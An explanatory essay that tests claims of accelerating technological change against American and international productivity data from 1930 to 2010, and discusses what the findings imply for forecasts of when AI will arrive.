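# Has technological change been accelerating? The record from 1930 to 2010 and what it implies for AI timelines

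## What it means for technological change to accelerate

Technological change is the invention of new tools and methods, the improvement of old ones and their spread through a society. The idea that it is accelerating dates back at least to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann talked of the "ever accelerating progress of technology". From the 1980s on, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) based forecasts on this idea. They reasoned that if each decade brings more change than the last, machines with human-level abilities may arrive much sooner than recent experience suggests. Economists such as Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon argue instead that progress slowed after about 1970. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are fundamentally disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather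 than about the technologies themselves.

Some of the doubters expected, or hoped, that AI would transform the world. *Is technological change accelerating?*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called himself agnostic on the question in a speech at the Singularity Summit and mentioned Peter Thiel and Michael Vassar as sceptics. Thiel, one of the best-known doubters, founded this annual conference on future technology with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in acceleration, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Vassar was a regular speaker. The post probably dates from the second half of 2010, since one comment links to a page from July of that year. The most likely match for the speech in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* archive is Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, "Simplified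 humanism and positive futurism".

Thiel had given his reasons at the 2009 Summit. According to The New Atlantis, he argued that American real wages had been flat since 1973 and that the financial crisis was really a technology crisis, because credit is a claim on future growth and that growth had not come. He thought the most dangerous scenario might be that the Singularity, a future burst of change too fast for people to follow, takes too long to happen. A writer for Discover understood his main argument to be that economic projections assume innovations that may never arrive. One reader of the New Atlantis report disputed the evidence, arguing that pay had risen a good deal when health insurance and other benefits were included, and that average annual hours worked had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008.

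Personal impressions don't settle the question either, because they conflict. In a passage that appears in the Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, born in 1956, wrote that he had seen less technological progress than his parents, let alone his grandparents. A commenter on the LessWrong post got the opposite impression from his own parents, who did not remember impressive new things appearing as often as they do now.

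### Larger gains, steady rates and rising rates

People disagree about whether technological change has accelerated partly because they mean different things by "accelerate". Suppose an index of technology starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year. It reaches 221 after 40 years and 488 after 80, gaining 121 points in the first 40 years and 267 in the next 40. This is acceleration if we measure the points gained each year, but a constant pace if we measure percentage growth, with the index doubling every 35 years. Change accelerates in the percentage sense only if the growth rate itself rises. If the rate were 2% for the first 40 years and 3% for the next 40, the index would reach 720.

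| Growth in the first and second 40 years | Index at years 0, 40 and 80 | Points gained in each span | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal points each year | 100, 221, 342 | 121, 121 | 1.0 |
| 3%, then 2% | 100, 326, 720 | 226, 394 | 1.7 |
| 2%, then 2% | 100, 221, 488 | 121, 267 | 2.2 |
| 2%, then 3% | 100, 221, 720 | 121, 500 | 4.1 |
| 7.2%, then 7.2% | 100, 1,600, 25,600 | 1,500, 24,000 | 16.0 |

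In the row where growth drops from 3% to 2%, the slowdown is severe in percentage terms, yet the second span still adds far more points than the first. "More changed after 1970 than before" and "growth slowed after 1970" can therefore both be true of the same series. Economists normally compare percentages, and when they write of acceleration without qualification, they mean a rise in the percentage rate.

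Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. If the percentage rises as the index gets larger, doubling times shrink and the growth is hyperbolic, which means that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A commenter at Econlib (2005), an economics site, asked whether taking the 1.6% annual productivity growth of 1960 to 1992 and projecting it for another thirty years is a linear forecast or an exponential one. It is exponential, since the 1.6% compounds. A forecaster can therefore reject acceleration in the economist's sense and still be extrapolating a curve that gets steeper every year. A commenter in the LessWrong thread remarked that a parabola and an exponential both bend upwards but give very different predictions twenty years out.

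### Kurzweil's decade-doubling claim

Kurzweil gave the strongest version of the acceleration thesis in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he wrote that the "paradigm shift rate", which he equated with the overall rate of technical progress, was "currently doubling (approximately) every decade". A paradigm shift in his usage is a fundamental change of approach, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He repeated the claim in a San Francisco talk, *Kurzweil's Law* (2005).

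The mechanism he proposed is positive feedback. People use the more capable methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so progress accelerates. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, which increases the acceleration. As evidence, he cited the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, and the falling cost of computation. A LessWrong commenter suggested that population might explain the same history, because more people means more inventors and finer specialisation. Progress would then look exponential until birth rates fell in the most populous regions, after which it would stagnate. The commenter admitted that this theory looks incomplete, because China was populous but technologically stagnant between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries.

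Whatever the cause, the claim that progress doubles every decade is specific enough to check. If the 1930s brought 1 unit of progress, the 1940s would bring 2, the 1950s 4 and the 1960s 8, for a total of 15. The next four decades would bring 16, 32, 64 and 128, for a total of 240. So the years 1970–2010 should contain 16 times as much progress as 1930–1970.

Kurzweil could object that this test is too strict. He wrote that the rate of progress "currently" doubles every ten years, and he added that the rate of acceleration is itself growing, which implies that earlier doublings took longer. He also estimated that the whole twentieth century contained about 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A constant ten-year doubling time would give 14 years if the rate rose smoothly, or 20 if it rose in steps. A constant doubling time of about 18 years would match his estimate and lower the forty-year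 ratio from 16 to about 5, which seems like a fair lenient version of the test. But his forecast for the twenty-first century uses a constant ten-year doubling time. Ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress, which is his headline figure of about 20,000.

It also matters what "progress" means. If the percentage growth rate of productivity had doubled every decade, an economy growing at 2% a year in the 1930s would have grown at 32% a year in the 1970s and 256% a year in the 2000s. No economy grew like that. A more charitable reading is that the absolute gain doubles every decade, which corresponds to steady growth of 7.2% a year, the last row of the table. With steady growth of 2% a year, the second span's gain is 2.2 times the first, well short of even the lenient test, so eighty years of exponential growth does not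 necessarily support Kurzweil's claim.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Kurzweil's unit, the paradigm shift, is hard to count without a good deal of judgement. Productivity has the advantage that statisticians estimate it every year by roughly consistent rules. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It goes up when people find better methods, but it also goes up when employers simply buy more of the same machines, so economists try to separate the two. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to a combined index of labour and capital, and its growth is a rough measure of technical and organisational progress. The calculation goes by the name of growth accounting:

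$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha \, g_K + (1-\alpha) \, g_L$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_K$ that of capital (such as machines and buildings), $g_L$ that of hours worked, and $g_A$ that of TFP. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Income shares are used as weights because, in a competitive economy, what an input earns reflects how much an extra unit of it adds to output.

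Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital's share is 0.3. Capital then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of output growth and labour contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2% a year, of which 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 points come from growth in capital per hour worked and 1.1 points come from TFP.

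TFP growth is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital, so it includes every error in measuring the other terms. If half the factories stand idle in a slump, measured TFP falls even though technology has not worsened, which is why careful comparisons run from one peak of the business cycle to another. Better schooling also raises measured TFP unless statisticians adjust hours worked for it. An invention that people enjoy for free may not show up in measured output at all.

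### Invention, adoption and economic effect

A new technology appears in the record when someone invents it, when people adopt it, and when it changes economic output, and these moments can be decades apart. Suppose an engineer in 1935 builds a machine that halves the labour needed for a task that takes up 10% of all hours worked. Firms install it at an even pace between 1945 and 1965. By 1965 the same output takes 5% fewer hours, so output per hour is about 5.3% higher. That adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth in output per hour for those twenty years. After 1965 the extra growth stops, even though every firm now uses the machine.

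Someone counting inventions would date this progress to 1935, while someone surveying workplaces would find the machine most common after 1965. Someone tracking productivity growth would see the gain between those dates. If firms need another ten years to reorganise their work around the machine, the gain would instead run from 1955 to 1975, straddling the 1970 dividing line. All three would be right, so a finding that inventions peaked in one period doesn't conflict with a finding that their effects peaked in another.

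Several commenters on LessWrong made versions of this point. One guessed, without data, that people had needed 50 to 100 years to exploit the scientific discoveries of the nineteenth century and only 25 to 50 years for those of the twentieth. On that view, adoption could speed up while discovery slowed down. Another pointed out that inventors had patented turbines in the 1790s, long before anyone could build metal parts precise and strong enough for a jet engine. Once the enabling technique arrived, many old ideas became practical at once, which made the early twentieth century look more inventive than it was. A third proposed asking what fraction of the world's economic activity uses technology that is 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 years old, but gave an example that shows how hard this is to measure. A farmer grows genetically modified tomatoes, ships them by air and sticks a barcode on each. Farming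 is more than 5,000 years old, tomatoes reached much of the world about 500 years ago, and the barcode is recent, so it isn't clear how much of the farmer's work belongs to each age.

Each new innovation can also add less to the economy than the one before. In the Econlib discussion, the economist Barkley Rosser granted that patent counts could support a claim that the rate of innovation had doubled. But he denied that productivity growth must double with it, since research may have decreasing returns.

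For AI, the technology in the average household may matter less than the best technology anywhere, as a LessWrong commenter argued about Yudkowsky's concerns in particular. If a single project with the most advanced computers could build a transformative AI, slow change in kitchens and cars is little help in predicting when it will do so. Another participant replied that ordinary technology still contributes, since people with better health and more free time have more chance to be inventive.

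### Timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people describe it as fast or slow. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2100 and a takeoff that lasts a week, or human-level AI in 2030 and a takeoff that lasts twenty years. Timelines and takeoff speed are still related, because in a slow takeoff AI has large effects before it is far beyond human level. In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky complained that people who expect a slow takeoff, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano does, usually also expect AI's large impact to be further in the future.

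In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky described an accelerating-change school, led by Kurzweil, which holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology. In its strong form, the school also holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when AI will arrive. He contrasted it with the intelligence-explosion school, his own and that of the statistician I. J. Good, which holds that minds able to improve their own design would start a new feedback loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that an intelligence explosion is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup. His agnosticism about the historical record is consistent with this, since the new loop would begin with the machines, regardless of the earlier pace of change.

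A story of Kurzweil's suggests that timelines can depend heavily on whether technological change is accelerating, though one LessWrong commenter thought the answer would hardly alter anyone's forecast unless progress went into full reverse. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 calendar years: ten at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times. If the rate instead doubled smoothly every decade, the same progress would take about 30 years. It would take the full hundred at a constant rate, and about 139 if the rate shrank by half a percent a year.

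## American productivity between 1929 and 1941

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economic historian Alexander Field argued that US firms adopted new technologies and practices so widely between 1929 and 1941 that total factor productivity (TFP) grew faster than in any comparable peacetime period of the century. These years include the whole of the Great Depression. If technological change had been speeding up for a century, productivity should have grown fastest in recent decades. Field also argued that researchers built up a stock of barely exploited techniques in these years, which firms then drew on in the 1950s and 1960s. Productivity statistics can test the claim about adoption directly. The claim about the stock of techniques is harder to check, because a technique doesn't affect productivity until someone uses it.

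### Why the comparison ends in 1941

Field took his figures from the economist John Kendrick, whose 1961 book *Productivity Trends in the United States* gives annual indexes of output, labour and capital. Kendrick had found nothing remarkable about the 1930s. He calculated that TFP in the private domestic economy, meaning all private business including farms, grew by 2% a year from 1919 to 1929 but only 1.6% a year from 1929 to 1937.

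Field objected that this was not a true peak-to-peak comparison, because the economy was still depressed in 1937. The unemployment rate was 3.2% in 1929, 14.3% in 1937, 14.6% in 1940 and 9.9% in 1941. A revised series by the economist Michael Darby, which doesn't count people in government relief jobs as unemployed, gives 9.2% for 1937 and 6% for 1941. The economy had not fully recovered by 1941 on either series, but that year was the closest match to 1929 before the United States entered the war.

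Rearmament probably did little to distort the comparison between 1929 and 1941, because firms had hardly had time to learn new methods from it. Military spending more than tripled in 1941, to $6.3 billion, or about 5% of national output, but this was only 2.5% of what the government would spend on the military from 1941 to 1945. The spending could put idle people and factories back to work, which makes 1941 more comparable with 1929.

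With 1941 as the end point, Kendrick's data for the private nonfarm economy show productivity growth peaking in 1929–41, as do the data in a 1957 article by Robert Solow, a founder of growth accounting.

| Growth per year, private nonfarm economy | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, Kendrick's data | 2.02% | 2.31% | 1.29% |
| TFP, Solow's data | 0.78% | 2.36% | 0.89% |
| Output per hour, Kendrick's data | 2.27% | 2.35% | 1.71% |

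Solow's numbers are weaker support than they look, because he built much of his analysis on Kendrick's preliminary data. Output per hour (last row) grew only slightly faster in 1929–41 than in the 1920s, but the source of the growth changed. In the 1920s some of it came from extra capital per hour worked, whereas in the 1930s private firms added so little capital that almost all of the growth counts as TFP. The record Field claims is therefore for TFP growth, and it depends on measuring capital correctly.

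The result also depends heavily on the last four years. In the private domestic economy, productivity grew 1.6% a year from 1929 to 1937 and 2.27% a year from 1929 to 1941, which implies growth of roughly 3.6% a year between 1937 and 1941. Part of that faster growth must have been recovery, as firms put idle capacity back to work. Counting the recovery is legitimate in a peak-to-peak comparison, since the same idle capacity had held down the 1937 figure, but it makes the result sensitive to how complete the recovery was in 1941.

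### What was improving

If the productivity figures reflect real technical progress, laboratories and particular industries should show signs of it. American companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, compared with 66 between 1919 and 1928. Field (2026) reports in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, an essay restating his thesis, that employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. These numbers measure effort rather than results, and much of the work would have produced results after 1941. They fit the claim about a growing stock of techniques better than the claim about adoption. The results did include nylon and television, though, and several scholars' lists of major inventions peak in the 1930s.

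The industry figures are better evidence on adoption. In electric utilities, annual TFP growth rose from 2.51% in 1919–29 to 5.55% in 1929–41. In telephones it rose from 1.60% to 2.01%, then fell to 0.53% in 1941–48. On the railways, which still held more than a quarter of private non-residential capital in 1941, it rose from 1.63% to 2.91%, even though their capital stock shrank after 1931. Field cites a 1940 study by Spurgeon Bell, which attributed the railways' gains in the 1920s to new investment and those in the 1930s to better organisation. Companies that couldn't raise money had to get more out of the equipment they had. Such gains raise TFP just as gains from new machines do, but someone who thinks of technological change as invention might not count them as progress.

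Road building made trucking and distribution more productive between 1929 and 1941, as the value of streets and highways rose from 6.5% to 10.7% of the value of the private capital stock. Governments paid for the roads, so the roads aren't counted among private firms' inputs, and some of what looks like technical progress is a return on public investment. This probably doesn't favour the 1930s much over the postwar decades, because the stock of roads grew almost as fast in 1948–73 (4.2% a year) as in 1929–41 (4.3%).

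Field also credits factory electrification. Nineteenth-century factories distributed power through overhead shafts and belts. Once each machine had its own small electric motor, managers could arrange machines to suit the work and move production into single-storey buildings. But Field says most of this happened in the 1920s. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, estimate that electricity, counting spillovers to the factories that used it, added 0.37 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1919–29 and 0.20 points in 1929–41. So electrification can help explain why growth stayed high in the 1930s, but not why it would have been higher than in the 1920s.

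The better explanation for the faster growth is that more sectors contributed to it. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) finds that manufacturing accounted for 83% of TFP growth in the private nonfarm economy in 1919–29 but only 48% in 1929–41. TFP within manufacturing grew only half as fast as it had in the 1920s, but the overall rate rose because transport, utilities and distribution had also begun to improve quickly.

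Some economists have attributed the productivity growth of the 1930s mostly to causes other than technical progress. Claudia Goldin suggested that employers laid off their less skilled workers, which would raise average output per hour among those who remained. Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff found that the slump closed the least efficient car factories. Field answers that such effects should largely disappear when firms hire again, so they can't explain much of a gain measured from 1929 to 1941. This seems right for layoffs but less convincing for factories that closed for good, since that would raise average productivity permanently without any new technology.

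### Did the war do it?

American productivity was far higher in 1948 than in 1929. A common explanation is that firms became more efficient during war production through learning by doing, in which people get faster at a task as they repeat it. The best-known cases are airframe factories, where output per hour rose by 160% between early 1942 and late 1944, and Victory cargo ships, where the hours needed to build one halved within ten months.

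Field gives several reasons to doubt that these cases were typical. Across the munitions industries, output per hour rose by only about 25% from 1939 to 1944. In other industries it fell in 1942 and 1943, as the war drew away skilled workers, managers and investment, and there was little net gain over the war years. Full mobilisation also lasted only a little over three years. Much of the learning went from civilian to military production, since aircraft and ship builders borrowed methods that makers of cars, radios and vacuum cleaners had developed before the war.

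The timing is an even bigger problem for the wartime explanation. At the rates in the table above, about three quarters of the TFP growth between 1929 and 1948 had happened by 1941, 12 years into the 19-year period.

He later wrote a book on the subject, *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022). In his 2026 essay, Field calls the war a detour for productivity. He writes that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 and had only partly recovered by 1948. Factories had to switch suddenly to goods they had little experience making, and most of what they learned applied to products they stopped making soon after the war. Shortages also hurt productivity. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off 97% of America's natural rubber, and German submarines stopped the tankers that had carried oil to the East Coast. Producers responded by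 hoarding materials, which deepened the shortages. On this view, the war was a triumph of production, with more than 300,000 aircraft built between 1940 and 1945, but that output took enormous inputs.

This is a strong case that the war did not cause the gains Field measured up to 1941, but a weaker one that the war contributed little to growth in the 1950s. He acknowledges wartime advances in radar, welding, light metals and the mass production of penicillin, which could have raised productivity after a delay, as he thinks nylon and television did. Aggregate productivity figures cannot separate the delayed effects of 1930s research from those of wartime research.

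### Better-educated workers

The main challenge to the thesis concerns the quality of labour. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) rebuilds the American growth accounts for 1899–1941 across 38 industries and estimates that TFP in the private domestic economy grew by 1.86% a year in 1929–41. That is slower than the 1.98% for 1948–60 and the 2.21% for 1960–73 in the official Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series, which starts in 1948.

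To see why their estimate is lower than Kendrick's, split the growth of labour input into growth in hours worked, $g_H$, and growth in the average quality of an hour, $g_Q$:

$$g_A = g_Y - \alpha\,g_K - (1-\alpha)(g_H + g_Q)$$

The other symbols are the same as in the earlier growth-accounting formula. An increase in $g_Q$ lowers TFP growth, $g_A$, by the same amount multiplied by labour's share of income. Kendrick adjusted for people moving into better-paid occupations and industries, but he treated workers within an occupation as equally productive over time. A clerk who had finished high school counted the same as a clerk a generation earlier who had not. Leaving out this rise in education matters a great deal for the period, because the share of 14-to-17-year-olds enrolled in high school rose from 11% in 1900 to 68% in 1938.

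Bakker and colleagues grouped workers by industry, sex, age and education, and weighted each group by its average pay in the 1940 census. If a well-paid group grows as a share of the workforce, labour input goes up even when total hours don't. They estimate that labour quality grew by 0.8% a year in 1899–1941, compared with Kendrick's 0.3%. Labour's share is about 0.7, so the extra 0.5 points reduce annual TFP growth by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points. That is nearly all of the difference between Kendrick's estimate of TFP growth for those years (1.66%) and theirs (1.29%).

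For 1929–41 alone, the new estimates put growth in labour quality at 0.59% a year, compared with Kendrick's 0.20%. Labour's share of income was 0.77 in this period, so this correction lowers productivity growth by 0.30 percentage points. Weighting capital differently lowers it by another 0.11 points. Kendrick in effect weighted assets by their purchase price, while the new estimates weight them by what they would cost to rent for a year. This gives machines more weight, because they wear out faster than buildings and so cost more to rent relative to their price. Together, the two corrections reduce Kendrick's estimate of productivity growth from 2.27% to 1.86% a year.

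The labour correction is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers had to infer workers' schooling in the earlier censuses from the 1940 returns, and they assume that differences in pay reflect differences in productivity. But the BLS makes a similar adjustment for the postwar years, so leaving it out of only the earlier period would bias the comparison towards the 1930s.

A rough check supports them. In the BLS data, TFP accounts for 60% of the growth in output per hour in 1948–60, so output per hour must have grown by about 3.3% a year. Kendrick's methods put TFP's share for those years at 71%. If output per hour grew at a similar rate in his data, his methods would give TFP growth of about 2.3%, about the same as the 2.27% he found for 1929–41. So the 1930s lose their clear lead over the 1950s if we use either method for both periods. Output per hour grew much faster in the 1950s,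 at about 3.3% a year against 2.5% in 1929–41.

The new accounts support Field's view that growth in the 1930s was broad. Wholesale and retail trade contributed 0.49 of the 1.86 percentage points, more than any other industry, and farming came second. Manufacturing TFP growth fell from 4.7% a year in the 1920s to 2.3% in the 1930s.

### Older machines

Field reports that Robert Gordon's ranking of periods also changed when he revised his measures of labour and capital in 2000. Gordon had first found that TFP grew faster in 1928–50 than in 1950–64, at 1.90% a year against 1.47%. The revised figures were 1.05% a year for the earlier period and 1.13% for the later one.

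The changes to labour affected both periods about equally. An adjustment to the quantity of capital flipped the ranking. It added 0.96 percentage points a year to capital growth in 1928–50 and subtracted 0.45 in 1950–64. With capital's share at about 0.3, this lowers TFP growth in 1928–50 relative to 1950–64 by 0.3 × (0.96 + 0.45) = 0.42 points, almost the same as the original gap of 0.43.

Gordon's adjustment has three parts. He added streets and highways to the capital stock, which favours the earlier period because roads grew faster after 1950. He also added factories that the government built for the war and private firms ran, which favours the later period and roughly cancels the effect of the roads. Finally, he changed how long assets stay in use. Official statistics give each type of asset a fixed lifetime, but Gordon assumed that firms kept old buildings and machines for longer when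 they were investing little, as in the Depression and the war. If so, more capital would have been in use by 1950 than the official series shows, so capital would explain more of the growth and TFP less.

Field accepts that the capital stock aged but thinks Gordon counted only one of the consequences. Newer machines tend to be better in ways that statisticians miss, so an ageing stock has fewer of these hidden improvements, and its true growth is slower than measured. Old machines may also do less work each year. Field compares them to the 1959 Chevrolets still running in Havana, which provide less service than they did when new. Both effects would bring the estimate of capital growth in 1928–50 back down. Field called Gordon's imputation relatively arbitrary, and this criticism has some merit because Gordon had no direct evidence on how long firms kept their equipment.

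Bakker and colleagues reject the assumption for the same reason. They tried the version in Gordon's 2016 book, which scales depreciation with investment, and found that it would lower their estimate for 1929–41 by another 0.18 points.

### How close the ranking is

Field has revised his own estimates upward. According to Bakker and colleagues, in 2011 he corrected for the unemployment that remained in 1941. He estimated that TFP rises by about 0.92% for each percentage point that unemployment falls. Unemployment was 6.1 points higher in 1941 than in 1948, so at full employment TFP would have been about 5.6% higher. Spread over twelve years, this adds 0.47 points to annual growth, raising his estimate from 2.31% to 2.78%. In 2013 he switched to a newer output series, which updates its price weights every year, and obtained 2.54% before correcting for unemployment and 2.97% after.

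Bakker and colleagues think no cyclical correction is justified. If relief workers are not counted as unemployed, unemployment in 1941 was only about 6%, which alone would shrink the correction by more than half. They also argue that the economy had already reached its peacetime capacity. Manufacturing wages rose by 10.6% in 1941 and consumer prices by 5%, which is hard to reconcile with a large reserve of employable workers. Many of those still unemployed had been out of work for a long time and did little to hold wages down. Annual reweighting in the newer output series can mislead when prices swing as sharply as they did in the 1930s.

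The table below adds each of these adjustments to the baseline of 1.86%. The results are approximate because most of the adjustments come from data that leave out farms.

| Assumption about 1929–41 | TFP growth per year | Faster than 1948–60 (1.98%)? | Faster than 1960–73 (2.21%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's longer-lived capital | 1.68% | No | No |
| Baseline | 1.86% | No | No |
| Smaller cyclical correction | 2.03% | Yes | No |
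| Newer output series | 2.09% | Yes | No |
| Newer series and smaller correction | 2.26% | Yes | Yes |
| Field's 2013 cyclical correction | 2.29% | Yes | Yes |

The dispute is over a few tenths of a percentage point, and reasonable choices can rank the 1930s first or third for TFP growth. The labour-quality adjustment is well founded and the cyclical correction is doubtful, so the evidence seems to favour the postwar decades, but not by enough to be confident. The published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), concludes only that the 1930s are "unlikely" to have had the century's highest TFP growth. In his 2026 essay, Field still calls the decade the most technologically progressive of the century and puts TFP growth at almost 3% a year, close to his corrected figure from 2013. He doesn't discuss the rival estimates.

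How long the acceleration lasted depends on which side of the dispute is right. If Field is right, the growth rate of American TFP peaked before the country entered the Second World War. Bakker and colleagues estimate that it rose from each period they compare to the next, starting at 0.64% a year in 1909–19 and continuing through 1960–73. By their estimates, TFP accelerated in the economist's sense for about half a century, though its growth rate rose far more slowly than a doubling every decade.

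Neither side finds that it continued. In the same accounts, TFP growth falls to 0.48% a year in 1973–89 and does not exceed 1.44% in any later period up to 2007. Gordon's estimates also fall sharply after 1970. A separate international dataset that Crafts and Woltjer use ranks the earlier periods differently, with American TFP growing by 2.27% a year in 1913–50 and 1.67% in 1950–74. It also shows a steep drop afterwards, to 0.56% in 1974–90.

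## American productivity after 1970

Robert Gordon gives the best-known account of this drop in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and a few other inventions of the late nineteenth century transformed American life in the century before 1970, and that later inventions have changed it much less. He estimates that TFP grew 0.46% a year in 1890–1920, 1.89% in 1920–70 and 0.64% in 1970–2014, figures that Bakker and colleagues restate.

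In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a short summary of the book, Gordon puts growth in output per hour at 1.50%, 2.82% and 1.62% a year in the same three periods. Subtracting TFP growth leaves about one percentage point a year in each period, the combined contribution of better education and more capital per hour worked. That contribution hardly changed, so TFP growth accounts for nearly all of the mid-century surge and the decline that followed.

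The table below turns these rates into levels, with both measures set to 100 in 1930. The levels are approximate because they use Gordon's 1920–70 averages for 1930–70 and his 1970–2014 averages for 1970–2010.

| Gordon's estimates | Index in 1930, 1970 and 2010 | Points gained in each span | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 100, 211, 273 | 111, 62 | 0.6 |
| Output per hour | 100, 304, 578 | 204, 274 | 1.3 |

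The mismatch in dates probably makes the later period look better by comparison than it should. Gordon describes a great leap forward in TFP between 1929 and 1950, which suggests that average growth was faster in 1930–70 than in 1920–70.

Kurzweil's claim implies that the gain after 1970 should be 16 times the gain before it, or about 5 times on the lenient version. Neither measure of productivity comes close. TFP gained little more than half as many points after 1970 as before. Output per hour gained more points after 1970 than before, but it started from a base three times as high.

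### The computer revival of 1994–2004

TFP growth was uneven after 1970. *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream*, a 2016 article on the blog Daily Quiddity, gives Gordon's estimates of annual TFP growth as 0.57% for 1970–94, 1.03% for 1994–2004 and 0.40% for 2004–14. Weighted by the length of each period, these average 0.64%, the same as his figure for 1970–2014.

Even during the revival, TFP grew only a little over half as fast as in 1920–70. If it had grown at the revival's rate throughout 1970–2010, the index in the table above would have gained 107 points, about the same as in the previous forty years.

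Gordon attributes the revival to a one-time change in office work. Firms replaced paper, card catalogues and filing cabinets with software and flat screens, and newspapers no longer needed Linotype operators to set their type. Output per hour grew by 2.26% a year during this change, compared with an average of 1.38% in 1970–94 and 2004–15. The extra growth stopped when the change was complete.

Gordon therefore left the revival out of his forecast. He took the 1.38%, subtracted 0.18 points because education is improving more slowly, and predicted that output per hour would grow 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040. His explanation fits the evidence on offices well, but his forecast also assumes that no comparable change will follow, which a single episode can't establish.

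Another cause may be that the gains came from so few industries. The Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown*, a collection of economists' essays, reports that the industries producing information technology made up only 2.5% of postwar output but accounted for most TFP growth after the 1970s. Since 2000, companies have moved much of this production abroad. This would lower American TFP growth even if the technology kept improving just as fast, so part of the later decline may not reflect slower invention.

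Recessions are a less likely cause of the long decline. The economist John Fernald's TFP series for American business corrects for idle capacity and workers' education. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) fits a straight line to the series' growth rates and finds that they fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010. The line is too crude to date the end of the revival, but it shows that the decline remains after correcting for recessions.

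### Europe and Japan

Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat have estimated TFP for 23 countries from 1890 onwards, which makes it possible to check whether the pattern is only American. But much of Europe's postwar growth was catch-up, which is weak evidence of how fast the best available technology was improving. According to Bakker and colleagues, output per hour in German manufacturing was 45% of the American level in 1936, and in British manufacturing it was 37% in 1938. European firms could therefore grow quickly for decades by adopting methods that American firms already used.

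Philippon uses the series to compare the average amount that TFP rose each year. The table gives his results in points, with American TFP in 1947 set at 100.

| | Points gained per year, 1947–90 | Points gained per year, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Euro area | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Denmark | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Sweden | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Percentage growth fell in all five. American TFP rose from 100 to about 199 by 1990 and about 277 by 2019, so its growth rate fell from roughly 1.6% to 1.1% a year even though the yearly gain in points increased. These rates are higher than Gordon's partly because the series doesn't subtract the effect of better education.

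The end of catch-up can explain why growth in the euro area and Japan fell towards the American pace, but not why it then fell well below that pace. The euro area has been losing ground to the United States since the mid-1990s, and Philippon attributes the whole gap in output per hour to TFP rather than a shortage of capital. Denmark and Sweden kept up with the United States. The slowdown in percentage growth was therefore not limited to the United States, but the much steeper decline in the euro area and Japan probably has local causes.

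### Growth by constant amounts

The American row of that table can be read as a slowdown or as steady progress. Philippon, an economist at New York University, prefers the second reading. Economists usually assume that TFP, $A$, grows by a constant percentage $g$, whereas he argues that it grows by a constant amount $b$. After $n$ years the two models give:

$$A_{t+n} = A_t\,(1+g)^n \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_{t+n} = A_t + b\,n$$

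Thomas Philippon estimates in "Additive Growth" that American total factor productivity (TFP), set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That gain was 2.45% at first, about 1.2% by the late 1980s, when TFP had doubled, and 1% by 2007. On this view, TFP kept rising by the same amount each year after 1970, and growth seems to have slowed only because economists expected a constant percentage increase.

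Output per hour still curves upward in this model, because firms invest more as technology improves. In the long run it is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. With capital's share, $\alpha$, at 0.3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8 as TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Living standards would therefore rise by ever larger amounts, even though their percentage growth would slowly approach zero.

Philippon fits both models to American data for 1947–83, where they look equally good, and uses them to predict 1984–2019. The additive forecast stays close to the actual path, while the exponential one ends up far too high. This test alone is weak evidence for the additive model, because the exponential forecast would also be too high if growth was exponential but its rate fell in the 1970s.

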